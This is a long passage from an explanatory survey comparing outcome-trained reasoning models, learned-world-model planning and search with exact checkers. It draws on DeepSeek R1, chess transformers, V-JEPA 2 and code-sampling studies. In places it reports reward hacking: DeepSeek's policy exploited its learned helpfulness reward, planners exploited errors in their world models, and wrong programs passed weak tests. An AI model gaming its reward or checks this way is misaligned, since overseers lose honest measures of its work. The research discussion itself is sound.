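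R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions grew steadily longer, and the count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold. That count is weak evidence on its own, since longer solutions contain more words of every kind. DeepSeek also reports that "wait" became much more common late in training, after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length to 65,536 tokens (word pieces), and both accuracy and length jumped. Some of the increase in "wait" may reflect the higher limit.

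Another doubt is whether the model learned to backtrack from RL or from its pretraining data. DeepSeek acknowledges that this data contained a lot of mathematical reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To test this, it used the same kind of RL to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. So the gains don't depend on copying earlier reasoning models. They do seem to require a capable starting model, since two other small models in DeepSeek's early experiments grew repetitive as their answers lengthened and did not improve on AIME.

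The finished R1 also adjusts how much it reasons to the difficulty of the problem, which taking a fixed number of samples can't do. On 2024 mathematics contests, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, and it solved 61.8% overall. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 24.7%. Taking a majority vote over 64 of GPT-4o's answers raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, which DeepSeek attributes to independent samples being unable to build on each other. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows that the training helped, but not how much of the gain came from searching in sequence.

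### What went wrong with DeepSeek's guided search

Early in the project, DeepSeek also tried a PRM and MCTS. Supporters of learned reasoning often cite *DeepSeek-R1*'s account of these attempts.

Two of DeepSeek's three reasons for abandoning the process reward model (PRM) concern the reasoning steps it scores. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. A line of algebra is an obvious unit, but an argument in prose has no such units. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Labels generated by models were not good enough, and labels written by people don't scale. Self-correction makes judging a step even harder, because it isn't clear whether "try x = 7" is an error if the model goes on to test and reject it.

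DeepSeek's other reason was reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit flaws in its reward. DeepSeek considers this inevitable once a learned PRM supplies the reward, and retraining the PRM to keep up takes more compute and complicates training. DeepSeek still found PRMs good at re-ranking a model's top answers and useful for guiding a search, but judged their benefit in large-scale RL too small to justify the overhead.

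DeepSeek modeled its MCTS attempt on AlphaZero's training loop. It prompted the model to mark off its reasoning steps with tags, so that a search could branch between them. It then used MCTS, guided by a pretrained value model, to find answers to a collection of problems. Finally, it trained the policy and the value model on the results and repeated the cycle.

The first difficulty was that there are far more possible continuations than in chess. DeepSeek therefore capped how many times the search could extend each node, and the search then tended to get stuck in local optima, meaning lines of reasoning that looked better than their neighbors but were not the best available. For example, suppose the cap is four and the policy writes the useful next step 10% of the time. All four extensions miss it with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If they do, further simulations at that node cannot add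 the step, whereas in chess a neglected move stays in the tree and the exploration bonus eventually leads the search to try it.

The other difficulty was the value model, which guides every step of the search, so its errors affect the text that the system generates and then trains on. AlphaGo improved because its value function kept getting better, but DeepSeek could not reproduce this with text. DeepSeek concludes that MCTS can improve answers at inference when paired with a pretrained value model, but that using search to improve the model repeatedly remains a major challenge.

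This is weak evidence against guided search in general. The account is about a page long and gives no scores, tree sizes or compute budgets, so readers can't tell how close the attempts came to working. DeepSeek warns that its failures don't mean these methods can't produce good reasoning models. The results are more convincing as a comparison of effort, since one team tried all three approaches and got a leading model from the one with the fewest parts.

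### Chess without search

Chess should be a hard test of whether networks can absorb the benefits of search, because strong chess programs have always looked ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate the results of a search without running one. They had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates from the position and the move alone. To play, the program rates each legal move once and plays the one with the highest rating.

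The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorizing positions can't explain this, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that isn't in the training data. The network did less well in a tournament among programs.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
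| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. Search added 566 Elo points to Leela's policy and 693 to AlphaZero's. The network of Ruoss and colleagues finished 412 points behind its teacher, which corresponds to scoring about 9% against it. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether larger networks would close the gap.

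The network's rating against bots on Lichess was also only 2299, nearly 600 points below its rating against people. The two groups of players seldom meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. People also tend to resign lost games, while bots play on, and bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Playing on matters because the network sometimes failed to make progress in winning positions, where it gave several moves nearly the same top score and had no plan that carried over from one move to the next. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by having Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%, which reintroduced a small amount of search to finish won games.

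The experiment shows that one pass through a network can replace a large part of a search. But the network learned from billions of search results, and Ruoss and colleagues don't expect this kind of training to produce a network that significantly beats its teacher. The experiment is good evidence that search can move from play into training, but it provides little evidence that a system could have done without search altogether. Newer networks have continued to improve, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that Leela's BT4 plays at grandmaster level with its policy alone. But the top engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a scale that isn't comparable with the table above.

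### Look-ahead inside a single network

A network that plays well without an external search might rely on a huge number of rules of thumb, or it might have learned to look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for internal look-ahead in Leela's policy network. The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal numbers, or activations, for each of the 64 squares.

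"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 chess puzzles, selected from 900,000 because Leela solved them and a weaker version of Leela did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should hold information about h4, where the third move lands, while it is still choosing the first.

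Jenner and colleagues tested this in three ways.

- They altered the position slightly so that the winning move no longer worked, ran the network on it, and copied the activations of a single square into a run on the original position. Copying the square of the third move at layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct first move by as much as a fall from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, leaving out the altered one and the target of the first move, had an average effect equal to a fall from 50% to about 37%.
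- They found a component in layer 12 that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- They trained a simple classifier to read the third move from the activations. It named the destination square correctly in 92% of the puzzles, against 15% when they trained it on a network with random weights.

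The first two tests matter most because they change the network and measure the effect on its play, whereas a classifier could pick up information that the network never uses. Together, the tests make a strong case that Leela uses look-ahead on hard tactical puzzles. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary positions, or that it compares several lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers alternative lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that other habits learned in training can override the look-ahead, so a network capable of look-ahead may still play the wrong move.

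Leela also had a search to learn from, because the version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from games in which an earlier model used MCTS. R1-Zero had no such examples and learned only from whether its answers were right. Jenner and colleagues also caution that their results don't allow direct conclusions about language models. The chess results make it plausible that a network can learn something like search, but the claim that language models learn it through outcome RL needs evidence from language models.

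### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

The most impressive results for this view came from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where the best pre-university students have two sessions of 4.5 hours to write proofs for six difficult problems. In 2024, two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems needed two to three days of computation.

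A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think read the problems and wrote its proofs in English within the time limit. It solved five of the six and earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The IMO's coordinators graded the proofs. OpenAI also claimed five of six with an experimental model that worked in natural language without tools or internet access. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Three former medalists graded the OpenAI model's proofs for the company, so its result had less independent confirmation than Google's.

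Neither system needed a proof checker to find its proofs during the contest, which is a success for reasoning in ordinary language. How much this weakens the case for external search depends on what else the systems were running. Google disclosed that Deep Think uses "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers. Google also gave the model extra reinforcement learning on multi-step proofs, access to a collection of good solutions, and general hints on how to approach IMO problems.

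Luong and Lockhart do not say how Deep Think decides which solutions to keep or combine. The model might read its own drafts and write a better one, which would fit this view well. A separate reward model might instead rank the finished drafts, which would make Deep Think a form of best-of-N, or prune unfinished drafts, which would make it guided search. The IMO confirmed that the submitted solutions were correct, but its review did not cover the system that produced them.

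OpenAI disclosed even less. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that Noam Brown confirmed the use of "new experimental general-purpose techniques" and more test-time compute, but shared no technical detail. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports hints that several agents worked together. If they did, something had to divide the work and choose among the results, and that could again have been a scorer.

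Parallel thinking is already used outside the laboratory. In September 2025, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think performed at gold-medal level in the finals of a university programming contest and solved a problem that no student team had solved. Breuer (2025) reports in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that subscribers could already use a lighter version. The Olympiad results don't settle whether this view or the case for explicit search is right, because they would support guided search if a learned scorer outside the model turned out to be selecting the proofs.

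### Self-checking is still scoring

Critics of this view doubt that it gets rid of search or scorers. A model that writes "this isn't working, try the ratio instead" has examined one branch, judged it and opened another. That judgment comes from a trained network, so it can be wrong in the same way as a reward model. In the algebra problem, suppose the model misreads the denominator as 3(x − 7) and gets x = 42. It checks this by substitution and finds that 42/(3 × 35) = 42/105 = 2/5. The check repeats the misreading, so it passes, and the model confidently gives a wrong answer.

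Supporters can point out that a separate scorer usually stays fixed while the search optimizes against it, whereas outcome RL trains the policy and its self-assessment together. If a model keeps accepting answers like 42, it loses reward, and training pushes it towards checks that catch the misreading. This is a good argument for problems that resemble the training problems and have answers that a rule can check, but the same judgment may not work on a business plan.

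DeepSeek's results also leave some room for methods outside the model's own reasoning. R1 scores 79.8% on AIME 2024 with a single solution, and DeepSeek notes that its reasoning can get stuck on a wrong path. A majority vote over several solutions raises the score to 86.7%, or 26 of the exam's 30 problems. At least one of 64 solutions is correct on 90.0% of the problems, or 27, so a perfect scorer choosing among the 64 could solve only one more problem than voting does. Tree search could still help, because a scorer that guided the reasoning itself might solve problems that all 64 attempts got wrong. DeepSeek says that both voting and MCTS can complement long reasoning.

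The more serious limit is the need for a reliable reward. *DeepSeek-R1* credits the method's success to rewards that the model could not easily exploit, which came from either rules or a language model that compared each answer with a known correct one. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. For open-ended requests it had to use learned reward models, and it saw reward hacking. As training continued, the score from its helpfulness model kept rising while the policy's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage. The paper describes scaling up pure RL for tasks without a reliable reward as an open challenge.

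OpenAI's Olympiad model may be a partial answer. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei, Brown and their colleague Sheryl Hsu describe using general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks instead of formal verification tools. They also say the model reported that it could not solve the sixth problem, which suggests that its self-assessment had some value even without an answer key. But there is no exact check for a proof in ordinary English, so training needs another way to decide which proofs to reward. If a learned grader decides, outcome RL has moved the scorer from the search into training, where the grader's mistakes are trained into the policy.

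## The case for planning inside a learned model of the world

A model that reasons in text can reject a bad line and write another, but a robot can't undo dropping a mug. Supporters of this view therefore want agents to plan inside a learned world model before they act. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Meta, gave the fullest statement of the view in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022).

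LeCun notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while machine-learning systems remain less reliable after millions of practice trials in simulation. He suspects that the teenager learns faster because she has a world model. She already knows that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast, so she doesn't need to learn this by trial and error.

### LeCun's architecture

The agent that LeCun proposes has six modules:

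- Perception turns sensor readings into a representation of the current state.
- The world model predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions.
- The cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun calls its energy. Lower is better.
- The actor proposes action sequences and revises them to reduce the predicted cost.
- Short-term memory stores states together with their costs.
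- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task and sets subgoals.

The cost of a state s has two parts, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). Engineers fix the intrinsic cost IC in advance, and training can't change it. For a robot, it might be high when the battery is low or a joint is overloaded. The critic TC learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so it is a value function for cost instead of reward. The actor looks for the action sequence that minimizes the total C(s₁) + … + C(s_T) over the predicted states. This is a form of MPC with a learned world model and a partly learned cost.

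Planning before every action is slow, so LeCun adds a fast mode in which a policy chooses actions without planning. The policy learns to imitate the plans found in the slower planning mode, much as AlphaZero's policy learns from its search.

LeCun's main technical proposal is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, called its representation. A predictor then uses the current representation and an action to predict the representation of the next observation. Because the model doesn't predict pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. MuZero can also leave such details out of its hidden states, but it learns those states from rewards and search results, whereas a JEPA can learn from video alone.

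This freedom lets the encoder give every image the same representation, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes two common ways to prevent this collapse. One adds a training penalty that keeps the representations varied, and the other computes the prediction targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

For long tasks, LeCun proposes stacking several world models. In his lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he gave the example of traveling from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level plans to reach the airport and catch a plane. Reaching the airport then becomes the goal of the level below, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. This is the least developed part of the proposal. LeCun calls hierarchical planning "a largely unsolved problem" and leaves open how the configurator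 would learn to divide a task into subgoals. *VJEPA* (2026) likewise notes that his hierarchical design lacks a concrete training objective or learning algorithm.

### Why LeCun thinks language models can't replace it

LeCun's best-known argument against generating text one token at a time is a short calculation. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

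P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.001, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concludes that only a major redesign could fix this.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and the model can never recover from one. Reasoning models violate the second assumption whenever they notice and correct a mistake. DeepSeek's R1 writes thousands of tokens per problem and still solves about 80% of AIME problems in a single attempt. Under the formula, getting 80% of 10,000-token solutions right would require e to be about 1 in 45,000. It's more plausible that many wrong tokens do no lasting damage. The same 2024 lecture described language models as not good for reasoning, planning or mathematics, and the Olympiad proofs of 2025 are strong evidence against the claim about mathematics.

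LeCun's other arguments hold up better. A language model can represent uncertainty by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but there is no way to list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun also argues that much common sense comes from physical experience and appears in no text. In his 2024 lecture, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times the text used to train a large language model. Bytes are a crude measure, since most of what a child sees hardly changes from one moment to the next, but a robot still needs information that text rarely contains, such as how far a cup will slide.

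LeCun still maintains that scaling up language models alone will not produce human-level AI, as he said in a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The success of reasoning models makes this claim harder to defend for mathematics and programming than for physical tasks.

### One planning step

Many planners of this kind use the cross-entropy method, which narrows a cloud of random plans around the best ones. A planning step works as follows:

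1. Encode the current observation into a representation.
2. Sample many action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution.
3. Roll each sequence forward through the world model.
4. Score the predicted results.
5. Refit the mean and spread of the distribution to the best-scoring sequences, and repeat from step 2 a few times.
6. Execute the first action of the final plan.
7. Observe the result and plan again.

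Suppose a robot hand has to move 10 cm to the right, and the planner looks only one action ahead. It first samples moves of −6, −1, 2, 5 and 9 cm. With a perfect model, the last two score best because they end 5 cm and 1 cm from the goal. Their mean is 7 and their spread is 2, so the planner samples again around 7 and might draw 4, 6, 7, 9 and 11. The best two are now 9 and 11, their mean is 10, and the robot makes that move.

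Planners differ most in how they score the predictions. TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang introduced in 2023, maximizes

R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + … + γ^(H−1) R(z_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) + γ^H Q(z_H, a_H),

where z is a predicted state, a an action, R a learned reward model, and γ a discount slightly below 1. The last term, Q, is a learned value function that estimates all reward after the H planned steps. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead, so this term can dominate. With γ = 0.99, predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and a final value of 20, the total is 20.4, of which 19.4 comes from the value function.

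Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks, using the same settings for every task, and reported better results than earlier methods. They also trained a single agent with 317 million parameters to perform 80 tasks with different simulated bodies. These results support planning with a learned model, but all the tasks were simulated and provided a reward to learn from.

V-JEPA 2, a system from Meta, needs no reward at all. A person gives it a picture of the desired result, and the planner minimizes

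‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁,

where P is the predicted representation after T actions, s the position of the robot's hand, z the current representation, and z_goal the representation of the picture. The double bars add up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. No reward model or value function takes part. The score still depends on a learned encoder, though, so a wrong result can score well if the encoder represents it much like the goal.

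### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Meta's researchers trained an encoder on video, then froze it and trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The recordings included successes and failures, without labels for which were which. Each action was a change in the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand.

The researchers then tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the robot recordings. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded robot actions and doesn't plan. Octo had already learned from more than a million robot recordings when the researchers fine-tuned it on the collection V-JEPA 2's data came from. The table gives average success rates across the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

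| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Planning did much better on most tasks that involved objects, though each success rate is uncertain because it comes from only 20 trials. The system grasped the box in 25% of trials but completed the pick-and-place task with it in 65%, even though that task includes a grasp. Extra goal pictures may have helped in the pick-and-place task.

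A second comparison supports LeCun's case against predicting pixels. The researchers gave the same kind of planner a different world model, based on Nvidia's video generator Cosmos. With Cosmos, the planner took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, even though it considered only a tenth as many samples. It reached a position in 80% of trials but never completed pick-and-place, while V-JEPA 2 in the same laboratory succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. The smaller number of samples could explain part of the gap in success rates, but using the same number with Cosmos would have taken about 40 minutes per action.

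These results are only limited evidence of long-range planning. In the timed comparison with Cosmos, both systems planned only one action ahead. For pick-and-place, people supplied the longer plan as three pictures: the hand gripping the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The system worked towards each in turn, for 4, 10 and 4 steps. *V-JEPA 2* acknowledges that pick-and-place without intermediate pictures would need longer plans. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

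Work since then has tried to make the score more informative. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* calls the performance of earlier JEPA planners "promising yet still limited". One difficulty is that distance to the goal can mislead a planner. A hand separated from a cup by a sheet of glass may seem close to the goal but still have to travel a long way around the glass. According to *VJEPA*, the value-guided method trains the representation so that the distance between two states approximates the value function for getting from one to the other. This should help the planner go around the glass, but it also brings back a learned estimate of the long-term future.

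LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which aims to build world models. He also co-authored LeWorldModel, a JEPA that learns end to end from pixels (cited in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, 2026). It's unclear whether the company has published its own planning results, so V-JEPA 2 remains the more informative test of his proposal on real robots.

### Dreamer: learning in the model, acting without it

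A world model can also be useful without any planning when choosing an action. Dreamer, a series of programs by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains a policy inside the model. *ARYA* (2026) lists the parts of DreamerV3: an encoder, a network that predicts how the state changes, a decoder that reconstructs the observation, a reward predictor, and a policy with a value function. The program starts from recorded situations, lets the policy act in the model for several steps, and uses the predicted rewards to improve the policy. In the real environment, the policy chooses each action in a single pass.

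DreamerV3 learned without human examples to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that requires a long chain of preparatory steps. A trained policy can therefore handle a long task without planning when it acts. However, a policy trained for particular rewards may need more training to pursue a new goal, whereas V-JEPA 2 can immediately work towards a new goal shown in a picture. Planning takes far more time per action, and 16 seconds per action is too slow for tasks that need fast reactions, such as catching a falling cup.

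In a direct comparison, Hansen and colleagues reported that TD-MPC2 performed better overall than DreamerV3. The two programs also train their world models differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning. Hamrick and colleagues ran a cleaner test with MuZero, keeping the world model fixed and switching only the planning on and off. They found that most of the benefit of planning came from search during training.

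The two approaches can also work together. *V-JEPA 2* suggests training a policy in the world model's predictions and using the policy's proposals as the starting point for planning. LeCun recommends replacing reinforcement learning with MPC, but he would still use reinforcement learning to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome.

### Prediction errors add up

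Planning several steps ahead requires a world model to use its own predictions as input, so an early error affects every later prediction. Suppose each predicted step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and one wrong step ruins the prediction. A prediction ten steps ahead is then right about 90% of the time, and one 100 steps ahead about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). LeCun uses the same formula against language models, and it is too pessimistic here for similar reasons, since some errors don't matter and others shrink.

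Real prediction errors are usually a matter of degree. Suppose the model adds an error of at most ε at each step and stretches any existing error by at most a factor L. After T steps, the total error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

For ten steps, this is 10ε if L = 1, about 26ε if L = 1.2, and about 113ε if L = 1.5. These are worst cases, but they show why a model that predicts one step accurately may be useless for a long plan. Longer plans are also harder to search. With only ten possible moves at each step, there are 1,000 three-step plans and 10¹⁸ 18-step plans.

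The usual way to handle model error is to plan over a short horizon and replan often. An experiment in *V-JEPA 2* shows why this can work. In one reaching task, the robot's hand needed to move 10 cm, but the model scored a move of about 5 cm as best. If the robot made the same proportional error every time but replanned from a new observation after each action, its hand would be about 5 cm from the goal after one action, 2.5 cm after two and 1.25 cm after three.

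Replanning can't undo mistakes such as breaking a mug, and a planner with a short horizon needs another way to account for what happens beyond it. TD-MPC2 uses a value function for this, and V-JEPA 2's pick-and-place tests used images of intermediate goals. A planner given only the final image of a cup on a shelf may not move the hand down to the table first, because that makes the scene look less like the goal. LeCun's proposed hierarchy would supply such subgoals, but V-JEPA 2's experiments did not test it.

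### Plans that exploit the model's errors

A planner tends to select plans that look better than they are because of prediction errors. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a mug can slide through a book. The error doesn't affect most plans, because they never touch the book. But a planner looking for the shortest route will favor the impossible one through the book, since it looks shortest. As with errors in a learned reward, comparing more plans makes the planner more likely to find one that relies on an error.

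Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this planner overfitting. They prove that when a planner chooses from a restricted set of policies, its loss compared with the best possible behavior is at most

(loss from the restriction) + 2 × (largest error in the model's estimate for any allowed policy).

Allowing more policies reduces the first term, because the set is more likely to contain a good one. It can also increase the second, because the set is more likely to contain a policy that the model badly misjudges. The best planner for an imperfect model may therefore be one that doesn't fully optimize against it.

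One way to restrict the planner is to give distant rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards matter over roughly 100 steps, and with 0.9 over roughly ten. Arumugam and colleagues generated random problems with ten states and two actions, estimated a model of each from between 5 and 50 short recordings, and planned with different discount factors. The true discount factor was 0.99, but planning with an intermediate value worked best. The best value rose with the amount of data.

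Planning as if some actions would be random produced almost the same pattern. This assumption lowers the value of a plan that works only if every prediction is exactly right, while a plan with some margin for error keeps most of its value. In a simulated moon landing, restricting the planner to simpler policies also helped. These problems were small, so the results are better evidence that the effect exists than of how much regularization a robot would need.

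Another common remedy is to train an ensemble of world models and average each plan's score across them, as Chua and colleagues did in 2018 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. If only one model predicts that the mug slides through the book, the other models' lower scores bring down the plan's average. Ensembles protect less well against errors that the models share, which are likely if they all learned from recordings without any books.

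How much a planner exploits errors in its model may depend on how it searches. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach goals without entering hazardous areas. The world models were JEPAs trained only on recorded data. Younger's planner takes a plan found by sampling and improves it with gradients, which measure how the predicted result changes when an action changes slightly. One might expect gradients to lead the planner to the model's errors.

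Younger measured the model's optimism as the return it predicted minus the return the robot received. The predictions were too high for every planner, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 when planning 30. For scale, the gradient-based planner's average return per episode was 1.30 in one set of tests on the easier task. Predictions for that planner were about as optimistic as those for the planners that only sampled, so Younger found no evidence that it exploited the model more.

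The sampled starting plan may matter. Without it, the gradient-based planner was the most optimistic at 20 and 30 steps, and in the main comparison it entered a hazard in 58% of episodes, against 21% with the sampled start. The result also doesn't show that any of the planners avoided exploiting errors. Younger expected some optimism because training had fitted the value function to better-than-average outcomes. The measure also combines errors in the value function, the rewards and the dynamics.

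Drawing more samples didn't reliably help either. On the easier task, Younger gave two sampling planners 128 times as many action sequences per round. One planner's average return rose from 0.87 to 1.15, and its hazard rate went from 23% to 24%. The other's average return fell from 0.98 to 0.94, and its hazard rate rose from 18% to 26%. On the harder task, both planners got higher returns and their hazard rates hardly changed.

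The learned model was much better at predicting danger than at predicting return. With a safety margin of at least 10 cm, the robot entered a hazard within the planning horizon after about 1 in 2,500 steps when the gradient-based planner's plan met the model's safety condition, and after about 1 in 33 when it did not. The robot carried out plans that failed the condition because it had no fallback, and most of the violations followed such plans.

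## The case that search scales only where results can be checked

When a robot's plan relies on a false prediction, the next observation often exposes the mistake, but a flawed proof or a buggy program can look fine until someone checks it. Supporters of the most sceptical view accept that a learned scorer can guide a search towards promising candidates, but they want an exact check to decide which one the system accepts.

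### The arithmetic of an imperfect checker

Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance that N independent attempts include at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.1 of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 65% for 10 attempts and 99.5% for 50. If an exact check is available, the system can keep sampling until an answer passes. Given enough compute, even a weak policy can then solve any problem on which it has some chance of success.

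Now suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. An attempt is correct and passes with probability p, or it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise it fails and the system tries again. The first answer to pass is therefore correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, this is 0.1/0.145, or about 69%. N does not appear in the formula. A larger budget makes it more likely that some answer passes, but the first answer to pass is still wrong about 31% of the time.

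| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Accepted answer correct, f = 0.05 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 9% | 50% |

A checker that wrongly passes one answer in 20 works well on problems the policy solves half the time, but is nearly useless on problems the policy solves once in a thousand attempts. People most want a large search on those hard problems.

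Rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If a checker rejects half of the correct answers and all of the wrong ones, the system needs about twice as many attempts, but every answer it accepts is right.

### What weak tests did to code generation

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling for computer programs. The researchers used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks that each come with a few unit tests. Language models wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, and those unit tests served as the checker. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it also passed the many additional tests in extended versions of the collections.

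Some wrong programs passed the original tests because the tests were too narrow. One task was to return the positive numbers from a list. The tests contained only whole numbers, so a program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed.

Among the programs that passed, those by weaker models were wrong more often. The formula predicts this even for a constant f, because a lower p means there are more wrong programs that could pass. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. This happens whenever the strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than the weak model's accuracy among programs that pass.

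Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if wrong programs do damage. They awarded 1 point for a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed, and gave nothing if no program passed. They deducted nothing for compute. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, making no attempts was best.

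Another attempt at a task helps on average only if p > c(1 − p)f, where p is the chance that the attempt is correct, f is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and c is the penalty for accepting one, relative to the benefit of a correct answer. With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, c must be below about 2.2. Easy tasks usually pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where p is too low to meet this condition.

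This also explains why the share of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of attempts, which at first seems to contradict the formula. Suppose that half of the tasks have p = 0.9, the other half have p = 0.01, and f is 0.05 for every task. After one attempt per task, about 6% of the passing programs are wrong, because most passing programs come from easy tasks. With unlimited attempts, every hard task also ends with a passing program, and the share of wrong programs rises to about 42%.

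These experiments used models from 2024, and a subset of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect. For some models, including the Code Llama family, the share of wrong programs rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. The limit of five attempts is therefore weak evidence about current models. The formula still applies to them, but a better policy raises p and more thorough tests lower f.

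### AlphaProof: a network proposes and Lean decides

Formal mathematics avoids this ceiling because its checker accepts no wrong answers. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a user states a theorem and then applies commands called tactics. Each tactic changes what remains to be proved, and Lean displays the remaining goals. Once none are left, a core program called the kernel verifies the whole proof.

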